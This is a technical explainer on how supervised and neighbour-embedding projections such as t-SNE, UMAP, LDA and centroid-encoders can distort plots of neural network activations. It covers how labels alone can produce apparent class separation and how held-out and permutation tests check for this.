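| Method | MNIST | USPS digits | Letters | Satellite images | Speech sounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Centroid-encoder | 2.61 | 2.91 | 23.82 | 8.97 | 7.52 |
| Supervised UMAP | 3.45 | 6.17 | 33.57 | 9.68 | 7.61 |
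| Supervised NeRV | – | – | 22.96 | 14.34 | 9.43 |
| Autoencoder | 22.04 | 16.49 | – | – | – |

The centroid-encoder is the best or close to the best of these methods on every dataset. Its lead over supervised UMAP on the last two datasets is much smaller than the standard deviation across test splits, which was 1.3 to 3.1 points. One method not in the table, a deep network that uses distances between all pairs of points, did better on both digit datasets, with errors of 2.03% and 2.46%.

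Some of the comparisons depend heavily on how well the researchers ran the competing methods. In the preprint, Ghosh and Kirby (2020) reported an error of 66.67% for supervised PCA on Iris, no better than guessing among three equal classes. In the published version, the error is 5.24%, compared with 3.29% for the centroid-encoder.

The map seems able to keep some of the arrangement between classes. Its plot of the satellite images ordered the soil types by dampness, as did Laplacian eigenmaps, a neighbour-preserving method that doesn't use labels. Supervised UMAP made tighter clusters but didn't put damp and very damp soil next to each other.

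Ghosh and Kirby also fitted the centroid-encoder to 4.5 million examples from particle physics, each labelled signal or background. They gave each class two centres instead of one mean, which could also help with a class like the cats. The classes partly overlapped in the plot of test data. After further training as a classifier, the two-dimensional map had a balanced accuracy of 80.4% and ranked signal above background almost as well as an earlier network with 300 dimensions (0.875 compared with 0.879, where 1 is perfect), so the overlap seems to be mostly real. Supervised UMAP produced three distinct clusters from the same data, although some signal points lay among the background.

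### Neighbour embedding with a network

A map can also preserve neighbours instead of reconstructing vectors. *Parametric UMAP* (Sainburg, McInnes and Gentner, 2020) uses the same links between points and the same attraction and repulsion as ordinary UMAP, but trains a network to compute the coordinates. In two dimensions, its trustworthiness was similar to that of ordinary UMAP, and t-SNE scored slightly higher than both.

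The researchers also combined the UMAP loss with a classification loss, mainly to improve classifiers trained with few labels. This raised accuracy on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST but lowered it on CIFAR-10, where pixel distances are a poor guide to class. For a plot, a UMAP term protects neighbourhoods more directly than a reconstruction term does, because it penalises separating linked neighbours even if a decoder could undo the separation.

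Contrastive learning trains a network by pulling some pairs of points together and pushing others apart. Neighbour embedding pulls nearest neighbours together. *Supervised Stochastic Neighbor Embedding Using Contrastive Learning* (Zhang, 2023) proposes pulling points of the same class together instead, and pushing different classes apart. This part of the loss does not depend on whether two points were close in the original space, so it could merge the day and night cats as readily as two neighbouring cats. The paper gives a formula but no experimental results, so there is no evidence yet of how its plots compare with those of supervised UMAP.

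### Placing new activations

All of these maps except a purely coordinate-based layout are functions. This is useful in practice because, after training, the analyst can compute the position of a new activation vector without its label and without refitting. The old points don't move, so new and old plots share the same axes.

Sainburg and colleagues found that their network placed new points several orders of magnitude faster than ordinary UMAP and only slightly slower than PCA. The network took longer to train than ordinary UMAP, but usually less than ten times as long.

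A learned map is convenient for a large or growing set of activations from one layer. It is less suitable for comparing different layers, or the same layer at different stages of training, because the units may not play the same roles. The map also gives every vector a position, even one unlike anything in its training data, so an unfamiliar input can land in the middle of a class without resembling its members.

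### Separation that comes from the map

A learned map can do some of the classification itself. In the photograph example, no linear projection can separate the means of the dogs and foxes. But the product

(unit 1 − 5.5)·(unit 2 − 9.5)

is 0.25 for both dogs and −0.25 for both foxes. A small network can approximate this product and multiply it by 40, which puts the species 20 units apart. The activations do contain enough information to tell the four animals apart, but the gap is the map's work, since their nearest neighbours in the studied layer are the same as before.

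The maps in these experiments have plenty of capacity to do this. For MNIST, the encoder of Ghosh and Kirby's map has layers of 1,000, 500, 125 and 2 units and about 1.35 million weights, compared with 1,568 for a linear projection of the same images to two dimensions.

Ghosh and Kirby's analysis of 4s and 9s illustrates how much a map can reshape the data. The first two principal components captured about 22% of the variance in the pixels. After a centroid-encoder with a single hidden layer of 784 units transformed the images, two components captured about 89%. They present this as a reason for the method's success. But the 89% is a share of the variance in the transformed data, so it doesn't mean that the plot preserves 89% of the variation in the original images.

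Testing on held-out points can show that a map has merely memorised its training labels, but it can't show whether the map or the studied network separated the classes. On MNIST, the centroid-encoder separated new digits with an error of only 2.61% using raw pixels, without a studied network. Ten clean groups in a centroid-encoder map of a digit classifier's hidden layer would therefore be weak evidence that the classifier had created them. Comparing that map with one fitted to the pixels, or to the activations of an untrained copy of the classifier, would be more informative.

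Adding a reconstruction term can make the map more consistent. Becker and colleagues found that ReNDA's plots varied considerably less across different samples of the same data than plots from its discriminant part alone. But a consistent map can still show false gaps between classes, since a map with enough capacity can learn to separate the same classes in every sample.

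## Distortions forced by two dimensions

Labels and flexible maps can create false gaps, but some errors occur with any method. Most high-dimensional arrangements of points can't fit in a plane without distortion, so any two-dimensional plot of them gets some distances and neighbours wrong.

### Equidistant classes

Three points in a plane can all be the same distance apart, as the corners of an equilateral triangle. A fourth point at that distance from all three has to lie outside the plane, and the four points form a tetrahedron. In general, k equidistant points need k − 1 dimensions, so ten equidistant classes need nine.

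In a plane, some pairs of the ten points must be farther apart than others. In *Geometrical Extrema Suggested by a Lemma of Besicovitch* (1951), Bateman and Erdős worked out the smallest possible ratio of the largest distance to the smallest for up to seven points. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) lists the proved value for eight points and a new record low for sixteen that an AI search program found. The table gives these ratios and the lowest one known for ten.

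| Points in the plane | Largest distance ÷ smallest distance | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1 | proved |
| 4 | 1.41 | proved |
| 5 | 1.62 | proved |
| 6 | 1.90 | proved |
| 7 | 2 | proved |
| 8 | 2.25 | proved |
| 10 | 2.78 | best known |
| 16 | 3.59 | best known |

For large k the ratio grows like 1.05√k, which is about 33 for 1,000 classes.

Projection methods don't aim for these ideal arrangements, and their plots can be much worse. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) found more than 2.5 million groups of three to eight roughly equidistant cells in gene activity data from mouse embryos. Groups whose cells were close together and groups whose cells were far apart scattered across the UMAP plot in the same way. In this dataset and another, the ratio of largest to smallest distance rose 4- to 200-fold in two dimensions. Eight equidistant points on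 their own force a ratio of only 2.25, so most of this distortion came from the methods and from fitting thousands of other cells into the same plane.

### Neural collapse

Training can push a classifier towards equidistant classes. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) kept training image classifiers after the classifiers had stopped making errors on the training images, and observed a pattern they named neural collapse. In the last hidden layer, the vectors of each class moved closer to their class mean. The class means, measured from the overall mean, approached equal lengths and equal pairwise angles, and therefore equal distances from one another. With C classes, the cosine of each angle approaches −1/(C − 1), or about −0.11 for ten classes.

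In a fully collapsed digit classifier, 3 would be no closer to 8 than to 1. A two-dimensional plot would still have to put some digits side by side and others at opposite ends. Those positions would reflect almost nothing about the network, but a reader might assume that it represents neighbouring digits more similarly.

Class labels don't solve this problem. For ten equidistant classes, PCA on the class means finds nine axes that each explain the same share of the variance between classes. Any two of them show 2/9 of that variance, about 22%, so the choice of two is arbitrary. LDA has the same tie if the spread within classes is equal in every direction. In real activations, small departures from equal distances break the tie and can determine which classes appear next to each other.

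But collapse is often incomplete. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) found that it often occurs on the training data but not on test data, so the positions of classes in a projection of held-out data may carry more information. Fang and colleagues (2021) showed that when some classes have far fewer examples than others, the symmetry can fail and the classifier's weight vectors for the small classes can merge. The layer also needs at least C − 1 units for all C classes to be equidistant, so a language model that chooses among 50,000 tokens can't achieve this with a few thousand units.

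Before interpreting the positions of classes in a plot, an analyst can check for collapse by comparing the distances between class means in the activation space. Ten classes have 45 such distances. If these are nearly equal, the plot's arrangement of the classes is mostly arbitrary. If cats and dogs are clearly closer to each other than either is to trucks, the arrangement could reflect a real difference.

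### Why methods widen the gaps

A plane also has too little room to show equidistant clusters at their original distances. In *Cluster and then Embed*, Coda, Arias-Castro and Mishne (2025) generated 5,000 points in ten equally separated clusters in ten dimensions. The clusters were distinct in the data but overlapped heavily in a PCA plot.

Their own method projects each cluster separately, then moves the flat clusters as rigid pieces so that the distances between them match the data as closely as possible. The clusters formed a ring with a radius of 4.40, and their average diameter was 7.32. A ring of that size has room for only about four such clusters (2π × 4.40 / 7.32 ≈ 3.8), so they overlapped. When the researchers doubled the target distances between clusters, the overlap almost disappeared.

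t-SNE produced a similar picture, with some clusters in a ring around the others, but it widens the gaps less openly. Its similarity function for the plot falls slowly with distance, so it can represent a moderate distance in the data by a much larger one. The wider gaps correctly show that the clusters are distinct. Their width is partly a way of saving the plot from overlap, and Coda and colleagues note that the relative positions of the clusters mean little here.

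### Adding a constant to every squared distance

*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma) shows that t-SNE can widen a gap without limit, because adding a constant to all squared distances does not change the neighbour probabilities it uses. t-SNE computes these probabilities as NeRV does, dividing exp(−dᵢⱼ²/2σᵢ²) by the sum of such terms over all other points, so the constant cancels.

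Adding c to every squared distance multiplies the numerator and each term of the denominator by exp(−c/2σᵢ²), which cancels. This holds for any width σᵢ, so t-SNE also selects the same widths. It then fits the plot to the same probabilities and produces the same result from the same starting positions.

A dataset with the increased distances always exists. One way to build it is to give each point its own extra coordinate, equal to √(c/2) for that point and 0 for all others. This adds exactly c to the squared distance between any two points.

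For example, two clusters might have a squared distance of 1 between points in the same cluster and 100 between points in different clusters. The table shows the effect of adding 9,900 to each squared distance. The silhouette score is (b − a)/max(a, b), where a is a point's average distance to the rest of its own cluster and b is its average distance to the nearest other cluster. A score near 1 means clear separation, and one near 0 means almost none.

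| | Original data | After adding 9,900 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Squared distance within a cluster | 1 | 9,901 |
| Squared distance between clusters | 100 | 10,000 |
| Distance within a cluster | 1 | 99.5 |
| Distance between clusters | 10 | 100 |
| Ratio of the two distances | 10 | 1.005 |
| Silhouette score | 0.90 | 0.005 |

Both datasets have the same t-SNE plot, so a reader who sees a wide gap between clusters can't tell whether points in different clusters are ten times as far apart as points in the same cluster or only half a per cent farther apart.

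Multiplying all distances by a constant doesn't change a t-SNE plot, and neither does adding a constant to all squared distances. Bergam and colleagues combine the two operations by shrinking a dataset until its squared distances are tiny, then adding 1 to each. The points are now almost equidistant, but the plot is the same. Every t-SNE plot could therefore also have come from a nearly equidistant dataset.

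So tiny changes to such data can completely change the plot. The researchers started with 200 equidistant points and changed the squared distances by at most 1%. t-SNE produced very different plots depending on the changes.

### An impostor for real cells

The same construction works on real data. Bergam and colleagues applied it to a standard dataset of 2,638 blood cells, each described by 50 numbers after preprocessing. The resulting "impostor" dataset had far weaker clusters by the silhouette score, and its table of distances looked almost uniform. Yet its t-SNE plot was nearly indistinguishable from that of the real cells.

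However, adding a constant does not change the order of the distances, so each cell in the impostor has the same neighbours, in the same order, as in the real data. A tree diagram built by repeatedly merging similar cells also kept its structure, though the differences between its levels were much smaller. Whether the clusters in the impostor's t-SNE plot are artefacts therefore depends on how a cluster is defined. The plot is badly wrong if clusters must be far apart relative to their size, but right if it is enough that each point's neighbours belong to its own group.

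The second definition can be more useful for noisy data. Noise that is independent in thousands of dimensions adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance, so it can hide a real difference between groups in a table of distances. This addition has little effect on t-SNE. When the researchers sampled two clusters from normal distributions in 250 to 4,000 dimensions, the distances became more uniform as the dimension grew, but the plots stayed much the same. This insensitivity exaggerates weak clusters, but it can also help an analyst find them.

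Trustworthiness and continuity depend only on neighbour order, so they give the same scores for the impostor and the original. The analyst has to look at the distances themselves to learn how wide a gap is.

Several class-informed methods share this weakness. NeRV and ClassNeRV compute their neighbour probabilities with the same formula, and class-constrained t-SNE includes the ordinary t-SNE cost. Class labels affect which errors matter or where points go, but they don't restore the lost information about distance.

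UMAP behaves similarly, but its links stay the same when every distance, rather than every squared distance, grows by the same amount. This is because UMAP subtracts each point's distance to its nearest neighbour before weighting the links. In the blood cell test, UMAP also produced similar clusters for the real data and the impostor, but in different positions. Supervised UMAP starts from the same links.

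Many analysts run PCA before t-SNE. This breaks the exact invariance because PCA discards some of the added distance, but it doesn't remove the problem. In tests on 1,000 points from two clusters in 100 dimensions, datasets with very different cluster separation still gave similar t-SNE plots after PCA.

### One point that hides two clusters

t-SNE can also fail to show clusters that are really there. Bergam and colleagues generated 400 points in two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, which t-SNE separated as expected. They then added one point at the mean of all the others, and the two clusters disappeared from the plot. PCA hardly reacted to the new point. The same thing happened to t-SNE with 1,000 and 5,000 points.

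The mean has this effect because it is unusually close to everything in high dimensions. If n points are all at distance 1 from one another, their mean is at distance

√(½ − 1/(2n))

from each of them, or about 0.71 for 400 points. The two clusters are nearly equidistant in this sense, so the added point becomes the nearest neighbour of most of the data. It takes a large share of each point's neighbour probability, and t-SNE pulls points from both clusters towards it.

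The effect is strongest when t-SNE uses few neighbours. When the effective number of neighbours is one, each point gives all its probability to the added point. Bergam and colleagues prove that in this case one can't tell from the plot whether a dataset has a silhouette score of 0.42 or no clusters.

Another test used 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics, which a language model turned into vectors of 1,024 numbers. Adding 220 specially placed points, about 10% of the data, halved the silhouette score of the topics in the t-SNE plot. UMAP was less sensitive than t-SNE to a single point, but several points could still change the shape of its clusters.

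The points in these tests were chosen to cause damage, but an analyst could add one by accident. The mean activation vector is a natural reference mark for a plot, and it lies exactly where the harmful point lay. It is safer to leave the mean out when fitting the projection.

### Outliers that look ordinary

t-SNE pulls outliers toward the rest of the data. Bergam and colleagues measure how far an outlier stands out by the width of the empty strip between it and the other points, divided by the diameter of those points (or by 1, if the diameter is less than 1). They prove that in a t-SNE plot of a large dataset this ratio can't exceed about 3.27, however extreme the outlier is in the original data. In practice the ratio was seldom above 0.2, and some outliers landed among the other points.

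The bound arises because t-SNE makes each point's neighbour probabilities in the data add up to 1, however far away its nearest neighbour is. Even a remote point is therefore treated as similar to at least one other point. In the plot, similarity depends on actual distance, so it would be tiny for a remote point. t-SNE reduces this mismatch by moving the point closer to the others.

One test used a sample of 5,050 financial transactions with 30 features each, 50 of them fraudulent. PCA kept most of the frauds apart from the ordinary transactions, but t-SNE mixed them together. Outliers don't necessarily make the rest of the plot less clear. When 1,100 outliers were added to the BBC articles, the topics stayed as clear as before, and the outliers were hidden among the topics.

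UMAP also suppresses outliers, and tends to put them deep inside clusters, while t-SNE more often leaves them at the edge. An activation vector unlike any other could look like a typical member of a class. A table of each vector's distance to its nearest neighbour would reveal such outliers.

### The plot that t-SNE considers best

Li and Mossel (2026), in *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE*, study the plots that are optimal by t-SNE's own criterion. For equidistant points, the optimal plot is a single dot. Every pair of points has the same probability in the data, so a perfect plot would also give every pair the same probability, which requires equal distances. More than three points in a plane can only be equidistant if they all coincide.

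The researchers prove a similar result for points spread at random over a high-dimensional sphere, with the same σ for every point. As the numbers of points and dimensions grow, the best plot puts nearly all of the points in a tiny disc. Enlarging the disc doesn't help much, because most points in it have neighbors that were not close to them on the sphere.

t-SNE plots rarely look like a dot. The program starts from some initial layout and improves it in small steps, so it usually stops at a local optimum, which may be quite different from the best solution overall. Li and Mossel suggest that some good t-SNE plots may owe their quality to this. The starting layout and the number of steps would then be part of the reason a plot looks the way it does.

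They also removed a thin band around the sphere's equator, leaving two separate halves. t-SNE could generally separate the halves, but it lost the arrangement of points inside each one. For a plot of two classes, this would mean that the gap between them is real but the details within each class are unreliable. The experiments used far fewer dimensions than the theory assumes, so they don't settle which outcome is typical.

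### Neighbours that no flat plot can keep

Some limits apply to every projection method, not only t-SNE. Li and Mossel show that any map of random points from a high-dimensional sphere to a bounded part of the plane gives almost every point a false neighbour. This happens because adding points, within limits, leaves them well apart on the sphere but crowds them together in the plane.

In a plane, a central point can be the nearest neighbour of at most six others, because if two of them were less than 60° apart as seen from the centre, the farther one would be closer to the nearer one than to the centre. The limit is much larger in high dimensions, where the mean of the 400 points was the nearest neighbour of most of them. A two-dimensional plot therefore cannot preserve all of these relationships, whether or not it uses labels.

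Bergam and colleagues summarise *Compressibility barriers to neighborhood-preserving data visualizations* (Snoeck, Bergam and Verma, 2026) as showing that any method that reduces data to a fixed number of dimensions must misrepresent the neighbourhoods of almost all possible datasets. But almost all possible datasets have no simple structure, and analysts usually plot data because they expect some. For example, a layer's vectors can be plotted accurately if they lie close to a plane. Analysts can only check whether a plot is accurate by comparing it with the vectors.

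### Clusters that t-SNE does show

There are also proofs in t-SNE's favour. Li and Mossel describe two, both about early exaggeration, an initial phase in which the program multiplies the attraction between neighbours to gather them into groups. Linderman and Steinerberger (2019) proved that well-separated clusters shrink exponentially fast in this phase, but gave only an informal argument that the clusters end up apart. Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018) proved that they do end up apart if the clusters in the data are round and well separated.

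Both proofs multiply the attraction by a number proportional to the size of the dataset and take steps of about 1, whereas standard programs multiply it by 12 and take steps of 200. The proofs also describe the plot at the end of the initial phase, and Li and Mossel found that the final plot can look quite different. Even so, they help explain why t-SNE separates ten equidistant clusters that PCA plots on top of one another.

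The proofs show that clusters in the data will appear in the plot. They don't guarantee the reverse, so a reader can't rely on them to infer clusters in the data from clusters in the plot. The impostor cells show that clusters visible in a plot can be very weak in the data. A plot without clusters doesn't establish that the data has none, either. According to Bergam and colleagues, Yang and colleagues (2021) collected real datasets with clear clusters that t-SNE failed to show even after reasonable tuning. Those datasets did not meet the conditions of the proofs.

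The table sets out which readings of a plot each result undermines.

| Result | Reading it undermines | Where it applies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equidistant points don't fit in a plane | Cluster position: classes side by side are more similar | Any method, with four or more nearly equidistant classes |
| Adding a constant leaves the plot unchanged | Gap width and relative cluster size | Exactly for t-SNE, roughly for UMAP |
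| One added point can hide clusters | No visible clusters means no clusters in the data | t-SNE, and UMAP to a lesser degree |
| The distance of an outlier has an upper bound | Outliers: no remote points in the plot means none in the data | Proved for t-SNE, observed for UMAP |
| The best plot can shrink to a dot | Closeness within a cluster | t-SNE's best solution, not always the one it finds |
| A fixed number of dimensions can't keep most neighbourhoods | Every neighbour in the plot is a real one | Any method, for almost all possible datasets |

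### An elephant made of cells

Researchers disagree about what these distortions mean in practice. Chari and Pachter want biologists to stop relying on two-dimensional plots for exploring data. They compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the plot with its 30 nearest in the PCA space used as input to t-SNE and UMAP. The average overlap corresponds to at most about 10 shared neighbours. The order of other cell types around a given type also matched the original data poorly, with correlations of 0.4 or less.

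To illustrate the point, they trained an autoencoder to arrange cells in the shape of an elephant while preserving the distances between them as well as possible. By their measures, which compared average distances within and between cell types, the elephant was about as faithful as the t-SNE and UMAP plots.

Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reply that these measures are too limited. They accept that t-SNE and UMAP don't preserve distances. But when they measured how well the plots preserved neighbourhoods and classes, they found useful biological information in them. The elephant can match average distances between cell types and still scramble the neighbours of individual cells, so both sides can be right about it. Its score is evidence against reading distances from a t-SNE plot, but weaker evidence about whether the plot's groups are real.

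De Bodt and colleagues take a middle position and treat plots as a source of hypotheses that researchers then test in other ways. They used plots to find groups of retracted papers in a collection of abstracts, as well as wrong labels and duplicate samples. These are easy to confirm by looking up the papers or samples. De Bodt and colleagues also point out that clustering, which forces each point into a discrete group, can distort data even more than a plot but attracts less criticism.

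In another test relevant to class-informed plots, Chari and Pachter predicted the cell type or experimental condition of 30% of the cells from their 50 nearest neighbours. The predictions were consistently worse in two dimensions than in higher-dimensional versions of the data, even for supervised UMAP, which uses labels to help choose what to keep.

The second test used a UMAP plot fitted to real cells to place new points drawn at random from a uniform distribution. The random points had no clusters, but in the plot they had a structure like that of the cells. Like a learned map, a held-out UMAP projection can therefore make unfamiliar inputs look like members of the existing groups.

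## Class separation produced by the labels themselves

A class-informed projection can separate classes whose labels are unrelated to the data. When there are fewer points than dimensions, even a linear projection can separate them perfectly.

### Separating any labels with a linear map

Take n points x₁, …, xₙ in general position, which here means that the differences x₂ − x₁, …, xₙ − x₁ are linearly independent. There are n − 1 differences, so the space needs at least n − 1 dimensions. Now pick any position yᵢ in the plane for each point. A linear map can take any values on linearly independent vectors, so some linear map A satisfies

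A(xᵢ − x₁) = yᵢ − y₁ for every i

and therefore Axᵢ = yᵢ + (Ax₁ − y₁). The term in brackets is the same for every point, so it only shifts the whole picture. To separate the classes, choose the same yᵢ for all points in a class and a different one for each class. Every class then lands on a single point of its own.

The proof does not depend on what the labels mean. Suppose an analyst has 300 activation vectors of 4,096 numbers each. Unless some of the vectors are duplicates, the 299 differences between the first vector and the others are almost certainly linearly independent. A linear map can then separate any classes the analyst defines, including all of the about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible splits into two classes. The same argument applies to samples of up to 4,097 points.

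LDA searches for this kind of map because zero within-class scatter along the map's axes makes the ratio J infinite. The four lung cancer subtypes in Jung's plot could shrink to four points for this reason.

Suppose the 4,096 numbers in each vector are independent noise with standard deviation 1, and the labels split the 300 vectors at random into two classes of 150. Among the axes of length 1 that project each class to a single point, the one that separates the classes most puts them about 7.1 apart. (The difference between the class means has variance 2/150 in each dimension. The differences within classes span 298 dimensions, leaving 3,798, so the distance is about √(3,798 × 2/150).) That is only 8% of the typical distance between two of these vectors, which is about 90. But the plot shows two separate dots, and a program that scales its axes to fill the screen hides how small the gap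 is.

### More points than dimensions

With more than d + 1 points in d dimensions, a linear map can't collapse the classes for every labelling, but it can often still put two classes on opposite sides of a line. In 1965, Thomas Cover counted the labellings for which this is possible. His count applies when no hyperplane contains more than d of the points. Let N(n, d) be the number of two-class labellings of n points that a hyperplane can separate.

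Adding one more point extends each separable labelling in at least one way. It extends it in two ways if a separating hyperplane can pass through the new point, since a slight tilt then puts that point on either side. Projecting the old points from the new one shows that N(n, d − 1) labellings have this property, so

N(n + 1, d) = N(n, d) + N(n, d − 1)

This is the rule that generates Pascal's triangle, and its solution is

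N(n, d) = 2 Σₖ C(n − 1, k), for k from 0 to d

where C(n − 1, k) is a binomial coefficient. Dividing by the total of 2ⁿ labellings gives the probability of at most d heads in n − 1 tosses of a fair coin. For vectors of 4,096 numbers, the shares are:

| Points | Share of two-class labellings that a hyperplane separates |
| --- | --- |
| 4,097 or fewer | 100% |
| 7,500 | over 99.99% |
| 8,000 | 98.5% |
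| 8,194 | 50% |
| 8,400 | 1.2% |
| 9,000 | less than one in a trillion |

Perfect separation of two classes is therefore weak evidence until the points outnumber the dimensions by more than two to one.

Even then, LDA still finds some separation in meaningless labels. Averaged over all ways of shuffling the labels of two classes, the share of variance along the LDA axis that lies between the classes is exactly d/(n − 1), whatever the data (as long as they fill all d dimensions). For 300 points in two equal classes, a typical result is:

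| Dimensions | Variance between classes | Gap in within-class standard deviations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 3% | 0.4 |
| 50 | 17% | 0.9 |
| 150 | 50% | 2.0 |
| 299 | 100% | each class is a single point |

Reducing the activations to 50 principal components before running LDA therefore helps a lot, but chance alone still produces a visible gap. Without that step, an analyst studying 4,096 units would need about 41,000 points to reduce the share to a tenth.

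### Random labels in supervised UMAP

Supervised UMAP can separate random labels too, although it uses links between neighbours instead of a linear map. Lightrun's *Supervised dimesion reduction overfitting* reproduces a 2021 discussion in which a user gave UMAP 400 rows of 50 random zeros and ones, with a random label of 0 or 1 for each row. The two classes separated clearly, and the user asked how to tell such a result from a real difference.

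A UMAP developer, jc-healy, suggested lowering target_weight but found that the points still formed two distinct blobs at the minimum of 0. This happens because, even at 0, UMAP weakens the links between points with different labels and leaves same-label links unchanged, and random data has no structure of its own to hold the two classes together. With the user's n_neighbors = 25, each point has 24 others as neighbours, and about 12 of them share its label by chance, so about half of its links are weakened.

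Lowering n_neighbors also weakens the effect of the labels. With n_neighbors = 5, each point has four neighbours, so one point in 16 has no neighbour with its own label. Such points can keep their links to the other class, which keeps the two classes connected. But jc-healy warned that a low setting also weakens the real structure. To show this, the developer gave random labels to 400 points on a "swiss roll", a rolled-up sheet in three dimensions. Reducing n_neighbors from 15 to 5 reduced the false separation but also tore the sheet.

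No setting therefore removes the problem without a drawback. ClassNeRV's design avoids much of it, and the method produced no obvious separation of random labels. For other methods, the analyst has to measure how much of the separation comes from the labels.

### Held-out projection

One way to measure it is to see where the projection puts points that it was not fitted to:

1. Split the points into a training set and a held-out set before any step that uses the labels, including the choice of settings. Keep related points, such as tokens from the same text, in the same set.
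2. Fit the projection to the training vectors and their labels.
3. Apply the fitted map to the held-out vectors without using their labels.
4. Plot the held-out points and colour them by class.
5. Score the separation, for example by assigning each held-out point the class of the nearest training points in the plot.

In the example with 300 vectors of noise, the training points form two dots 7.1 apart. New vectors from the same source form a single cloud centred midway between the dots, with a standard deviation of 1. Fewer than one in 2,000 land as far from the centre as the dots are, and the two classes mix completely.

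Now suppose the class means really are 2 standard deviations apart in some direction. An ideal classifier would then label 84% of new points correctly. The training plot hardly changes, with the dots 7.4 apart instead of 7.1. In the held-out plot, the class means are only about 0.5 apart, and assigning each new point to the nearer dot gives the correct class 60% of the time. A weak held-out result can therefore mean there were too few training points to find a real difference.

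If the classes separate on held-out data, the labels are related to the activations in a way that carries over to new inputs from the same source. The relation might come from something other than the labeled property, such as text length if one class has longer texts. The separation also doesn't establish that the classes form clusters in the activation space, or that the network uses the difference between them.

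### Permutation tests

A permutation test measures how much separation the method produces when the labels are meaningless:

1. Choose a separation score before looking at the results.
2. Fit the projection with the real labels and compute the score.
3. Shuffle the labels among the points, keeping the class sizes the same.
4. Fit the projection again from the beginning, including any tuning, and compute the new score.
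5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 B times, and count the number b of shuffles that score at least as high as the real labels.

The p-value is then (1 + b)/(1 + B). With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible value is 0.001.

The refitting in step 4 is essential. If the analyst only shuffles the colours on the original plot, the colours mix, which makes the original labels look meaningful even when they are also random.

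The choice of score also matters. In the noise example, a classifier gets 100% of the training points right with the real labels and with every shuffle, so training accuracy gives a p-value of 1 whether or not the classes differ. Held-out accuracy avoids this problem, and in this example so does the width of the gap, which lets the test detect a difference too small to see by comparing the two plots. Shuffled labels give gaps of about 7.12 with a standard deviation of 0.08, so only about one shuffle in a thousand would reach the gap of 7.37 that the real difference produces.

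A small p-value means that the separation is larger than the method usually creates from unrelated labels. It is a poor guide to the size of the real difference, since most of the 7.37 is still an artefact. As with held-out projection, the real difference may also be caused by something that merely correlates with the labels.

Shuffling individual points is wrong when the points are not independent. Suppose 300 token vectors come from ten texts, five in each class. Tokens from the same text tend to resemble each other, so the real labels could produce more separation than nearly every shuffle just because they give all tokens in a text the same label. The analyst should shuffle the labels of whole texts instead. There are only 252 ways to do this, or 126 if swapping the two class names doesn't count, in which case the p-value can't go below about 0.008 however many tokens there are.

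### Simplices and hierarchies in language models

Controls of this kind were central to a dispute about language models. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024; presented at ICLR 2025) studied how the last layer of a language model represents concepts such as "animal" and "mammal".

That layer multiplies a vector for the text so far with an unembedding vector γ(y) for each token y, and the results determine the probability of each next token. Park and colleagues first whitened the unembedding vectors:

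g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − mean of γ)

After this step, the vocabulary has the same variance in every direction and no correlations between directions. They then estimated a vector for each concept from a list of words. With m for the mean of the whitened word vectors and S for their covariance, the direction is

u = S⁻¹m / ‖S⁻¹m‖

and the concept vector is (u · m)u. This is close to LDA for two classes, where the axis is S_W⁻¹d. The vocabulary as a whole has mean zero after whitening, so m is roughly the difference between the concept's words and all other words.

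The researchers assumed that a concept vector should change one concept and leave others alone, and derived two predictions. First, adding the "animal" vector to a text's vector should make all animal words more likely without favouring mammals over birds, so the "animal" vector should be at right angles to "mammal" minus "animal" and to "bird" minus "mammal". Second, the vectors for a set of categories, such as mammal, bird and fish, should form the corners of a simplex (a triangle for three categories, a tetrahedron for four), with the words of each category gathered around its corner.

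Park and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2B, which has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens and uses vectors of 2,048 numbers. They took 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts, each with at least 50 words, from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy of meanings. The plots showed the expected triangles and right angles, and the results for LLaMA-3-8B were largely similar.

However, the separation proof applies to 50 words in 2,048 dimensions, so for any 50 words, some direction gives them all exactly the same value.

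### Random words with the same shapes

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) ran the same code on concepts that should not have this geometry. They used a set of emotions, in which joy and sadness are opposites, and a "nonsense" set of five categories, each with about 100 unrelated words. The nonsense categories formed simplices like those of the animals, and both the nonsense categories and the emotions appeared at right angles in the plots. The animal words also formed similar shapes with the random unembedding vectors of an untrained model.

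Their explanation is that whitening makes word vectors as close to orthogonal as it can, and high-dimensional vectors are nearly orthogonal anyway. In 2,048 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.02.

For parents and children, the result depends on the two lists sharing words as well as on near-orthogonality. Without shared words, if the "animal" and "mammal" vectors were orthogonal and equally long, the cosine between "animal" and "mammal" minus "animal" would be about −0.71, because the "animal" vector appears in both with opposite signs. Suppose instead that the lists overlap, all word vectors are orthogonal with length 1, and each concept vector is the mean of its list. For a parent list of six words and a child list of three of them, the dot product of the two means is 1/6, and so is the squared length of the parent mean. The parent is then exactly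 orthogonal to the child minus the parent. This works for any made-up hierarchy, including Park and colleagues' example of "dog", "sandwich" and "running" within a longer list that adds "France", "scientist" and "diamond".

Simplices are even easier to get, because any three concept vectors form a triangle unless they lie on a line, and any four form a tetrahedron unless they lie in a plane. Only the way words cluster around the corners could be informative, but in their simplex plots, Park and colleagues plotted the same words they had used to estimate the vectors.

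### Controls and replies

Park and colleagues' side replied in the comments on an earlier version of the critique, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*. They conceded that the original experiments had too few baselines and pointed to a second version of their paper, which added several. In some, the researchers shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words, so each list kept its words but the vectors no longer matched their meanings. In others, they estimated each concept from a separate random sample of 70% of its words, so a child concept's sample was no longer contained in its parent's.

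| Test | Real vectors | Shuffled vectors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Held-out words projected on their concept vector (prediction: 1) | near 1 | near 0 |
| Cosine of parent with child minus parent, all words (prediction: 0) | near 0 | near 0 |
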